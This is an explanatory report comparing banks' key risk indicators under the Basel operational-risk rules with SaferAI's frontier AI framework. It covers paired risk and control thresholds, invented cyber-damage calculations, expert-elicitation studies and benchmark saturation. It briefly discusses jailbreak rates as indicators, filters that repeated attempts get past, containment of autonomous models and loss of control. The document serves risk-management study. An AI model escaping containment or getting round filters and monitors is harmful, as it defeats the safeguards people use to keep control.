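# Banking key risk indicators as a model for frontier AI risk management

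## What are key risk indicators, and why apply them to frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Several of the companies that build them publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models, such as a model helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. Much of a safety framework consists of "if-then" commitments: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company will put certain safeguards in place before going further. Evidence of whether a model has such a capability comes largely from capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. These tests are often benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which the model gets a score.

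A promise of this kind is weak if its terms are vague. Suppose a company promises to add "stronger security" once a model can give "substantial help" to an attacker. Someone has to decide which test result counts as substantial help and how much security is enough. If nobody decides this beforehand, the company's staff will have to do so when the model is ready for release and delay is expensive.

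In February 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a framework meant to make these promises more rigorous with tools from older industries. Its main models are aviation and nuclear power, and it draws on finance mostly for governance, but two of its central terms are familiar in banking. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, with a threshold at which somebody must respond. A key control indicator (KCI) does the same for how well a safeguard works. SaferAI pairs the two, so that a measured rise in risk requires safeguards of a specified strength. Bankers and their supervisors have documented in some detail how to choose such indicators, who sets the thresholds and who must act on a breach, which makes banking practice the natural place to start.

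### Operational risk and the Basel rules

Banks use KRIs mainly for operational risk, which is the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Examples include a clerk adding an extra zero to a payment and a flood in a data centre. The risk that a borrower cannot repay is credit risk, which banks measure by other means. The definition of operational risk includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

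The definition comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Herstatt failed, and it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. The Committee has no supranational authority, and its conclusions gain legal force only when national authorities write them into their own rules.

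The Committee is best known for its rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Its first accord, in 1988, dealt with credit risk, and a 1996 amendment added market risk, the risk from movements in prices. Basel II, the framework the Committee released through the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in June 2004, added operational risk. Banks under these rules then had to hold capital against their own mistakes and breakdowns, which gave them a financial reason to measure those failures.

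Alongside the capital rules, the Basel Committee issues principles for managing operational risk day to day, currently set out in *Operational risk* (2026). These make the board of directors responsible for approving a statement of risk appetite, meaning the amount and types of risk the bank has decided in advance that it is willing to take. "Risk tolerance" here means the variation around that appetite that the bank will accept, whereas SaferAI uses the phrase for a level of risk that a developer must not exceed. Below the board, three "lines of defence" share the work: business units manage their own risks, an independent risk function challenges their assessments, and auditors or other independent reviewers check both.

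The Basel Committee now uses the broader word "metrics" for indicators. Metrics may be as simple as a count of events, and they should link clearly to particular risks and controls. Banks should track them over time against agreed thresholds or limits, and include any breaches in their operational risk reports. The Committee's *Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2011), which it has since superseded, had a separate entry for KRIs that defined them as measures of the main drivers of exposure to key risks. The Committee also observed there that banks often paired KRIs with escalation triggers. Both versions present indicators as one tool among several, alongside loss records, self-assessments and scenario analysis. The principles do not list indicators that every bank must track.

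### Risk, control and performance indicators

The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), guidance from a professional body for operational risk managers, divides indicators by what they measure. Risk indicators track exposure to a risk at a given time. Staff turnover is one example, because a team full of newcomers makes more errors. Control indicators track whether a safeguard is working, such as the number of network access rights that nobody has reviewed on schedule. Performance indicators, such as cumulative hours of system outage, measure how well targets are being met.

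The same number can belong to all these types. The Institute's example is a count of trades that the other party has not yet confirmed. The count is a control indicator for the team that confirms trades, because it measures work their control has failed to complete. The dealers who made the trades can read it, at best, as a performance indicator of their own errors. It is a risk indicator for the settlement team, who must exchange the money and securities, because an unconfirmed trade is more likely to go wrong at settlement. Whether a measurement is a KRI or a KCI therefore depends on who is using it and for what decision, which matters for any scheme that treats the two as separate inputs.

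Indicators also differ in timing. Lagging indicators record trouble that has already happened, such as last quarter's fraud losses, while leading indicators change before a loss occurs. Most managers want leading indicators, but the Institute warns that true examples are rare. They tend to measure causes, meaning the state of the people, processes, technology or market that makes a loss more or less likely. Extrapolating from past values does not produce a leading indicator, because the projection holds only if everything else stays the same. Many indicators are partly lagging and partly leading. A pile of unresolved customer complaints, for example, reflects past failures, is a present problem, and may foreshadow a lawsuit. Even a good leading indicator gives less warning by the time staff have collected and checked the data.

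### The life of an indicator

An indicator should begin with a cause of loss. *Six steps for preventive KRIs*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, makes finding root causes the central task. According to the article, many firms already have what they need. It treats a failed control as a cause of increased risk, so a control indicator in poor condition is itself a preventive risk indicator. The Institute recommends choosing indicators after a formal assessment of risks and controls, so that an auditor can later trace each indicator to the exposure it is supposed to track. It prefers counts, amounts and ratios to verbal descriptions, which are easier to misread and manipulate. It also prefers to start with a small set that staff collect by hand, because some organisations have built costly automatic feeds on the mistaken assumption that their indicators would never change.

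An indicator's threshold may be a cap, a floor, or a "collar" that sets both. Under the Institute's procedure, an organisation collects data for at least six months, and preferably a year, then considers the range of past values alongside its risk appetite and any public benchmarks. It sets the first threshold where the values begin to cause slight discomfort. This takes considerable judgement, and no formula turns a board's statement of appetite into a number. Thresholds that are too tight produce so many false alarms that people ignore them, while thresholds that are too loose alert managers only once a problem is already large.

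Indicators can be collected and reported on different schedules. A business may count its processing errors every day and send management a monthly total. Someone independent should check the figures before they are reported, and whoever supplies them should explain anything unusual. A team needs detailed indicators for its own risks, while a board needs a few that it can compare with the risk appetite it approved. The Basel Committee notes that too much data obstructs decisions, just as too little does.

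Escalation begins when an indicator's value crosses a threshold. In one of the Institute's illustrations, open customer complaints normally run between 50 and 100 a month. Local managers must act at 100, divisional managers are also told at 120, and general management is told at 150. The gaps between thresholds should be wide enough for the people at each level to fix the problem before it reaches the next. A bank can escalate immediately or wait to see whether the breach persists into the next reporting period. Either way, the bank should draw up an action plan with an owner, a named person to carry it out and a completion date.

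Finally, thresholds change, often soon after launch, when the first real data come in. The Institute expects them to tighten as an organisation gets better at managing the risk, and wants a written procedure for who may propose a change and who approves it. This procedure is needed because the easiest way to end a breach is to loosen the threshold.

### An example: overdue security patches

The following example is invented. A bank knows that intruders often get in through software flaws for which the vendor has already issued a fix, or patch. It therefore tracks the share of critical patch installations that are overdue, meaning that the machine still lacks the patch 14 days after release. Over a year of trial measurement, this share stayed between 0.6% and 1.8%, and the board has said that it has little appetite for intrusions through known flaws. The bank sets green below 2%, amber from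 2% to 5%, and red above 5%. In a typical month 4,000 installations fall due, so red means that more than 200 are late.

| Level | Who is told | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green: below 2% | Head of IT operations, in the monthly report | Keep to the normal schedule and explain anything unusual |
| Amber: 2% to 5% | Head of IT operations, managers of the affected business units, and the independent risk function | Appoint an owner for the backlog and clear it by a fixed date, starting with machines that face the internet |
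| Red: above 5% | Senior management and the operational risk committee at once; the board at its next meeting | Postpone other system changes, disconnect the most exposed machines, and report weekly until the share is below 2% |

The bank also tracks a key control indicator (KCI) for a different safeguard, the team that watches the network for intruders. Testers stage mock break-ins every month, and the KCI is the share that the team detects within an hour, which should be at least 90%. The bank can judge its residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, better with both indicators than with either alone. If 3% of patches are overdue and the team detects 96% of the mock break-ins, the bank has a patching backlog but its second safeguard is working. If 3% are overdue and the team detects only 60%, the KRI is still amber, but the residual risk is clearly higher, and the risk committee would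 have good reason to respond as if the KRI were red.

The example also shows how an indicator's type can depend on who uses it. The share of overdue patches is a key control indicator (KCI) for the staff who install patches, because it measures how well their own control works. It is a key risk indicator (KRI) for the managers whose systems depend on that work.

A simple traffic light can miss warning signs. Readings of 0.9%, 1.2%, 1.5% and 1.8% in successive months are all green, even though the share has doubled, so the Institute suggests an additional threshold on the trend. It also recommends one for values that repeatedly stop just short of the line, which can mean that a manager lets problems grow and intervenes only to avoid the alarm. A harder problem is that IT staff under pressure could reclassify some patches from "critical" to "important", which would improve the indicator but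 leave the machines as exposed as before. The Institute cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

### Indicators in the capital models

Basel II also used indicators to calculate how much capital a bank must hold. It offered three methods for operational risk. Under the simplest, the Basic Indicator Approach, a bank averaged its annual gross income over the previous three years, leaving out any year with zero or negative income, and held 15% of that average. The Standardised Approach was similar but used separate percentages, from 12% to 18%, for eight lines of business. Gross income is a rough proxy for the size of a bank's operations, but it does not change when the bank falls behind on software patches. Under these formulas, a bank whose income shrank would have needed less capital even if its systems were deteriorating.

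The third method was the advanced measurement approach, which let a bank use its own model if its supervisor approved. The BIS text required the model's result to be comparable to a 99.9th percentile over one year, roughly the loss that the bank would expect to exceed in only one year out of a thousand. Because no bank has a thousand years of records, the model had to combine four kinds of input: the bank's own losses (at least five years, or three when it first adopted the approach), losses at other institutions, expert scenarios of severe events, and what the Committee called "business environment and internal control factors".

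Indicators entered the risk estimate through the business environment and internal control factors. Loss records describe the bank's past, whereas these factors were supposed to make the estimate more forward-looking and reflect better or worse controls sooner. Basel II required each factor to be a meaningful driver of risk and, where possible, a quantity that others could verify. The bank had to justify how strongly its estimate responded to a change in each factor, submit that reasoning to independent review, and compare the results with actual losses over time. The Institute of Operational Risk concluded that indicators were the best way to meet these requirements, and that banks using the advanced approach were therefore indirectly obliged to run an indicator programme.

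In the December 2010 consultation draft of the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* guidelines for the advanced approach, supervisors acknowledged that the factors were hard to put directly into a capital model because they were subjective. They saw banks using the factors as an indirect input or to adjust the model's result afterwards. To continue the invented example, suppose the loss model puts the capital needed for technology failures at €400 million. Overdue patches have been red for two quarters and detection is below its floor, so the bank adds 5% and holds €420 million until both recover. Raising the figure is easy to defend, but the 5% is a judgement, and it would take years of loss data to show whether 2% or 20% would have been closer.

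Practitioners disagreed about how far this had got. In 2010 the Institute of Operational Risk thought there was too little consensus to offer sound-practice guidance on using indicators in capital calculations, though the introduction to its later update described them as a natural way for modellers to include the fourth input. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Business Environment Internal Control Factors* is less optimistic, reporting that the factors had "proved elusive" and that modellers had struggled to incorporate them. It argues for KRIs on management grounds, holding that a bank which monitors its environment and controls will handle operational risk better, however its capital model treats the data. The Basel Committee has since withdrawn the advanced approach, and its capital standard in effect since January 2023, *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, does not provide for internal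 models. The Committee's principles for managing operational risk still include thresholds, monitoring and the reporting of breaches.

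## How does SaferAI's framework tie measured risk to required safeguards?

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues set out SaferAI's framework in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). Five of the six authors worked at SaferAI, and the sixth, Fabien Roger, at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They were dissatisfied with existing safety frameworks, chiefly those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which made little use of other industries' experience of managing risk.

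Drawing on earlier reviews by SaferAI and by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they pointed to three gaps. The companies had not defined how much risk was too much, had not estimated their risks in numbers even roughly, and had no systematic way of identifying risks. They were most worried about the first gap. A company's safeguards always imply some level of risk that it will accept, but if the company never states that level, outsiders cannot judge it, and the risk can creep up with each more capable model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, later made the related point that a company that does not measure risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or show that they are enough.

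### Four components and where they come from

The framework has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

Identification starts with the risks already described in the literature. A developer may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Experts then conduct open-ended red teaming, probing the model for dangers without a fixed list of what to look for. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, the capacity to process a great deal of text at once. A developer that considers only the biology a model learned during training would overlook the possibility that a user pastes in the missing knowledge afterwards. The last part of identification is the risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm.

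In analysis and evaluation, the developer sets a risk tolerance and turns it into thresholds for its indicators. In treatment, the developer chooses safeguards, puts them in place and checks that they keep working. Governance determines who makes these decisions and who checks them.

SaferAI's framework takes its risk modelling from aviation and nuclear power. Engineers in both fields use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines event trees and fault trees. Event trees trace an initial fault forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees trace a disaster back to the failures that could cause it. Aviation also has the clearest example of a numerical risk tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight.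 No AI developer had published a comparable figure when Campos and colleagues wrote.

The framework takes the chief risk officer, the board's risk committee, and much of its approach to audit from finance and enterprise risk management, the practice of overseeing all of a company's risks through one central function. Its "if-then" form comes from existing AI policy. Campos and colleagues do not trace the terms KRI and KCI to any single industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI study that restates the framework, lists banking, aviation and nuclear power among the framework's sources.

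### The pairing rule

The developer first sets its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe the harm in words and quantify only its probability. For example, it could set a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues would prefer that regulators set the tolerance, but they want developers to set it until regulators do.

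Campos and colleagues compare the risk tolerance to a budget. A developer may take on risk up to the total and must decide how to divide it among capabilities, so one that wants to sell coding tools might allot a larger share to cyberattacks and less to everything else. Adding up these risks requires a common unit, but they suggest measuring cyber harm in money and biological harm in casualties, and they give no way to convert between the two.

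The second step is to estimate the quantities in the risk model. Because data are scarce, the estimates come largely from experts, for instance through a Delphi survey, in which they give figures over several rounds and can revise them between rounds. The experts might identify which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Tasks chosen this way form a benchmark whose scores correspond to estimated levels of real-world risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of claim this process should produce: above a certain benchmark score, one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

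From the risk model the developer then derives thresholds in pairs. If a KRI reaches its threshold, a KCI must reach a corresponding one. Campos and colleagues state the relationship in words, and it is easy to put in symbols. Let T be the tolerance, x the level of the risk indicator, k the strength of the safeguards, and R(x, k) the residual risk. The required control is

k\*(x, T) = min { k : R(x, k) ≤ T }

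that is, the weakest safeguards that still keep residual risk within the tolerance. Fixing any two of the three quantities determines the third. One might expect developers to fix the tolerance, measure the capability and then build whatever safeguards the formula demands. Campos and colleagues think it will more often work differently. Few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so k is close to a given, and what the developer can actually vary is how capable a model it builds.

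The developer then measures both indicators repeatedly, during training and after release. Capability tests should aim for an upper bound on what the model can do, so testers should try as hard to draw out its abilities as a real attacker would. Independent third parties should vet the procedure. If the developer cannot reach the required KCI threshold, it must pause development until it can.

The paper gives one fictional example, in which a developer whose model reaches 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (The paper prints "below $500M", evidently by mistake.) The security level comes from a RAND scale for how well a company protects its models against theft. This safeguard against hacking is incomplete, because a criminal with an ordinary customer account doesn't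 need to steal the model. A real rule for this risk would need a second KCI for misuse by customers.

### What the indicators measure

The most important KRI is the model's capability. Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch external KRIs, which track changes outside the model. Criminals may start using language models more, or someone may publish better scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Either change could raise the risk from an unchanged model. After release, developers can also set thresholds on actual incidents, which they may be able to find in the logs of requests to the model.

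KCIs come in three kinds, for three kinds of safeguard:

- Containment KCIs measure control over access to the model, usually as a security level that outside auditors confirm. The safeguards include isolated storage for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and programmes against insider threats. For a model that can act on its own, containment also means keeping the model in.
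- Deployment KCIs measure protection against misuse and accidents once people are using the model. One candidate is a score on a test of how easily users can "jailbreak" it, or talk it out of its restrictions. Another is the number of jailbroken interactions per month. The safeguards include filters on requests and answers, further training, and checks on customers' identities.
- Assurance KCIs apply once a model is plainly capable of serious harm, so that capability tests can no longer show it to be safe. The developer then needs positive evidence that the model will not cause the harm. The suggested example is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a given standard of accuracy. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models. They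 asked developers for credible plans to create one.

A KCI is supposed to summarise the combined effect of several safeguards in a single number, so that a developer can decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it. This works within one kind of safeguard, but the "smallest" sufficient control is less clear across all three kinds, because stronger security with weaker filters might leave the same residual risk as weaker security with stronger filters.

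The distinction between KRIs and KCIs is also not always clear. The paper treats the number of jailbroken interactions as a KCI, while SaferAI's online summary of the framework lists the percentage of jailbroken interactions as a possible KRI. Bankers have the same difficulty classifying unconfirmed trades. The ambiguity matters more in SaferAI's framework, because a developer that uses one measurement as both the KRI and the KCI in a pair has no independent check on its safeguards.

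### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, but the four factors are the ones that Murray and colleagues use in their models of cybercrime: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Suppose that without AI 20 criminal groups make 5 attempts a year each, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50 million. Expected damage is

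20 × 5 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year.

A developer's KRI is the score on a hacking test, with a threshold at 70%. Experts estimate that a model at that level would draw in 10 more groups and raise the success rate to 5%:

30 × 5 × 0.05 × $50 million = $375 million a year.

The model therefore adds $275 million in damage a year. If the developer tolerates $50 million of that, its safeguards must remove at least $225 million, so the required k is about 82%.

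The developer can also start from the available safeguards and calculate how much added damage it can allow before applying them. If the best safeguards remove only 60% of added damage, the most it can allow is $125 million, because the remaining 40% is $50 million, and it would have to stop at a less capable model.

The 82% refers to damage, which a developer cannot observe directly. The developer would have to use a proxy, such as the share of harmful requests its filters block, and the two can differ widely. If a filter blocks each request independently with 82% probability, an attacker who tries ten times has an 86% chance of getting through at least once.

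Now suppose the experts were wrong about one number, and the true success rate with the model is 8%. Damage before safeguards is then $600 million, of which the model adds $500 million. Safeguards that remove 82% of the added damage leave $90 million, well over the tolerance. The developer would have needed to remove 90% to stay within it. Neither indicator reveals the error, because the test score is still 70% and the safeguards still work as measured.

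Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. If the developer had required safeguards that cut added damage by 90% from the start, they would have been sufficient despite this error, but not after a second one. If 40 groups joined in instead of 30, added damage would be $700 million, and these safeguards would still leave $70 million.

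How many groups join in depends partly on who can use the model and at what price, which a hacking test does not measure. SaferAI acknowledges in its online summary that thresholds should combine capabilities with deployment conditions, including how many copies of the model may run. It left these conditions out to keep the framework close to what developers already do.

The example also simplifies the tolerance by expressing it as an average. An average loss of $50 million a year could mean one $50 million attack every year or a $5 billion disaster once a century. The Cybench illustration limits the chance of a very large loss, so it would treat those two cases differently.

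### Why most of the work comes before training

Campos and colleagues place most of this work in the planning phase, before the final training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the finished model. One reason is that strong protection against theft can take a long time to build. Another is that once a model is ready and its release is near, commercial pressure gives the people who decide what counts as adequate protection a strong incentive to settle for less. A developer that works on risk alongside its research can also avoid delaying a safe product.

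Before training begins, the developer should set its risk tolerance, build its risk models and define its pairs of thresholds. It should also predict which thresholds the model will cross, using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data that go into it. Measurement and open-ended red teaming remain for the training phase. Campos and colleagues want developers to address safety before release because some dangers, such as loss of control, could arise during training, whereas an aircraft mostly endangers people once it flies.

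This schedule depends on reasonably good forecasts. If training produces an ability that nobody predicted, the developer has to revise its risk models and thresholds when delay costs most, which early planning was meant to avoid. The framework provides for such revisions, and the halt applies regardless of the forecast.

### Who is responsible

Each risk has a risk owner, a senior manager responsible for how the company handles it. A chief risk officer runs the risk management process, advises the owners and challenges their decisions. The chief risk officer owns no risks, because a manager with a deadline to meet is badly placed to question whether work is being rushed. A central risk team supports the chief risk officer and prepares information for senior management and the board.

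The board oversees senior management's decisions, usually through an audit or risk committee. A separate body can play a similar role, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Campos and colleagues cite. Internal auditors may investigate any process in the company and report to the board's audit committee, not to the managers whose work they examine. External auditors add technical expertise that the internal team may lack. This structure closely resembles the banks' three lines of defence.

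Good governance also requires that staff can report problems without fear of retaliation, which people in aviation call a "just culture". Otherwise, Campos and colleagues warn, each layer of management has an incentive to pass on good news and withhold bad news, which leads the leadership to underestimate the risk. The company should also tell outsiders about the risks its products pose to society, how it governs those risks, and any incidents.

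The working document is the risk register, which the developer updates continuously while its overall policy stays fairly stable. It has six suggested entries for each risk. For the invented hacking risk they might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | The senior manager in charge of the model's release |
| Risk level, for the riskiest model | $275 million a year in added damage before safeguards; $49.5 million after |
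| KRIs | Score on the hacking test, now 70%; police reports of criminal groups using AI |
| Mitigation status and KCIs | Filters and identity checks in place; estimated to remove 82% of added damage |
| KRI/KCI mapping | At a score of 70%, remove at least 82%; expected residual risk $49.5 million |
| Action plan | Reach 90% by June, with a named engineer and a budget |

Banks also keep risk registers. The mapping from measured risk to required safeguards is the distinctive entry in SaferAI's register, because it commits the developer in writing to a specific level of control at a given level of risk.

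### How this differs from a bank's thresholds

A bank's threshold mainly determines who must hear about a problem and who must act, as with the escalating alerts for customer complaints. Those people then decide what to do based on what they find. The Institute of Operational Risk does not tie 150 open complaints to a particular safeguard, such as a second signature on every large payment.

The Basel Committee similarly expects boards to ensure that managers detect and fix breaches promptly. It also expects banks to track approved exceptions to their limits and management overrides, so a bank can knowingly stay over a limit for a while. SaferAI's rule does not allow this. The developer sets the required control in advance and stops if it cannot meet it.

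The contrast is weaker for new products. The Basel Committee says that before approving a new product, a bank should consider the controls it needs, the residual risk, and any changes to its limits. SaferAI wants a similar assessment before a training run, but the Basel Committee does not prescribe a formula for deriving controls from measured risk.

The formula makes SaferAI's rule stricter but also harder to apply, because a developer cannot work out k\* without an estimate of R(x, k). A bank, by comparison, can respond sensibly to rising complaints without knowing how many dollars each one costs.

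Campos and colleagues admit that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how harms from frontier AI would come about, and that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. Such a demonstration would justify a particular pair of thresholds. Until it is possible, the pairs rest mainly on expert judgement.

The position had not changed much by September 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Its co-authors included Papadatos and Murray from the original SaferAI paper. Part of the difficulty is that probabilistic risk assessment, a borrowed tool, works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, as they largely can for a reactor or an aircraft. No comparable list exists for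 general-purpose models, because people use them for an open-ended range of tasks. Any harm that a developer fails to list is also missing from R(x, k), so the rule would call for weaker safeguards than the developer needs.

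## Can the indicators be tied to real harm, and do AI companies use them?

SaferAI's pairing rule requires an estimate of how much harm to expect at a given test score. In 2025 SaferAI's researchers tried twice to produce one, both times for hacking, where criminals already use AI and most losses can be counted in dollars.

### One benchmark and one step of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, began with a scenario in which a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or demands a ransom. They asked experts only about creating and deploying the malware. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of doing this without AI at 25%.

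The indicator was Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks that SaferAI also used in its fictional threshold. The time that the fastest human team took to solve each task serves as a measure of its difficulty. The researchers chose five tasks, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts to estimate the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The experts had 15 minutes per task to answer, discuss and revise.

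The experts estimated that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve essentially all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. They disagreed widely, and only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question. The researchers discarded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The study showed that experts can translate a benchmark score into a probability. It did not estimate harm, because malware is only one step in the attack and there were no numbers for the other steps.

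### Nine models of cyberattack

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the approach to whole attacks. Murray and colleagues published a general method, and a companion report applied it to nine scenarios. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of infrastructure.

For the companion report, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. The four factors in each model then combine as

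expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per success

where each p is the chance of completing a step, given that the attacker completed the previous one. Small improvements compound. An attack with ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time works about 35% of the time. If AI raises each step to 95%, the attack works about 60% of the time.

The researchers first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, drawing on past incidents and expert review. They then tied each factor to one of two benchmarks. They used Cybench for factors involving cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws taken from programmes that pay people to find them, for factors involving breaking into working systems. They rejected most of the two dozen benchmarks they considered, often because the questions were multiple-choice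 or because another language model did the grading.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), although several of the scenarios depend on it. The amateur phishing scenario showed the largest increase in risk from then-current AI. That result is therefore based on indicators that do not measure the main skill involved.

The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how each factor changes with the benchmark score, and nine took part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small companies, with ten factors and five levels of difficulty per benchmark, so each expert made up to 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and answered again privately. A study like this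 takes weeks or months.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to answer as five fictional experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The last stage was a Monte Carlo simulation, which combines uncertain numbers by repeated random sampling. In each run, the computer picked an expert at random, drew one value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. The spread of losses across many runs reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

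### How far to trust the numbers

Estimated risk was higher with then-current AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. Then-current AI here means a model that could complete 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. In some scenarios AI raised the risk mostly by increasing the number of attackers, and in others mostly by making attackers more likely to succeed or increasing the damage.

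The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the decrease probably comes from the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, the average in these models is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

In an invented example, the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $15 million, and the average is $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of $2 million but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls to $2 million. The simulated experts often narrowed ranges this way, so a scenario could appear safer even though none of them had lowered the best guess.

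In the ransomware scenario that the human experts worked on, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, estimates that are 54% too low on each of three quantities give a total about a tenth of what it should be. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

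Neither group was fully consistent. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less added risk from a more capable model. A developer that based its thresholds on those answers might weaken its safeguards as its models improved.

The risk models also omit safeguards. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full access to an AI system's abilities, because users could still jailbreak even frontier systems. They therefore estimated R(x, 0), the risk at capability x with no controls, whereas the pairing rule needs R(x, k). They suggest multiplying this estimate by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Without an estimate of that probability, a developer can use the models to help set a KRI threshold, but not to choose the KCI threshold that should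 go with it.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and a tenfold disagreement is enough reason to follow that advice. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which kinds of attack deserve the most attention. Published numbers are also much easier to refute than a prediction of "significant" harm, which makes mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts ten times the damage and recorded losses hardly change, someone can look for the factor that was wrong.

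### When a benchmark stops working

A KRI has to be able to rise when the risk rises. Murray and colleagues therefore looked for "unsaturated" benchmarks, meaning ones that still contained tasks existing models could not do. Cybench was unsaturated in October 2025, when they ran their last simulations, but it became saturated soon afterwards.

*Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives four models' success rates on Cybench, averaged over 10 or 30 attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in all of them. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks, for technical reasons, and no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the most capable models.

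A perfect score shows that a model is at or beyond the top of the scale. But the next model will also score 100%, however much better it is at hacking. The pairing rule therefore stops requiring stronger safeguards, even though the risk may keep rising. By the first study's estimates, the chance of creating working malware would stay between 40% and 65% for every later model. SaferAI's fictional threshold of 60% would apply equally to all four of these models.

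Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a harder test, released in late June by the testing company Irregular, that covers tasks such as running code on someone else's machine and reaching a restricted network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends test environments with active defenders, because Cybench-type puzzles may be close to saturation and networks without active defenders may follow.

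A new benchmark also needs a new set of expert estimates before its scores can be tied to harm, and this may be the harder problem. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Axios, "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." The human study took nine experts weeks or months for one kind of attack. At that pace, a benchmark could be obsolete shortly after the experts finish. Simulated experts are attractive despite their errors because they can redo the estimates quickly.

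### What company policies contained in 2025

Companies could still adopt KRIs and KCIs using rough numbers or precise verbal descriptions. To find out whether they had, Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

The results for the indicators themselves were weak:

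- Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on quantitative KRI thresholds. A typical threshold was "meaningful uplift", with no statement of how much uplift is meaningful.
- No company scored above 10% on quantitative KCIs for deployment, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed.
- No company scored above 50% on showing that its pairs of thresholds would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.
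- Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

Three of the frameworks illustrate what was there and what was missing. G42 is a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

| Company | Risk threshold | Control threshold |
|---|---|---|
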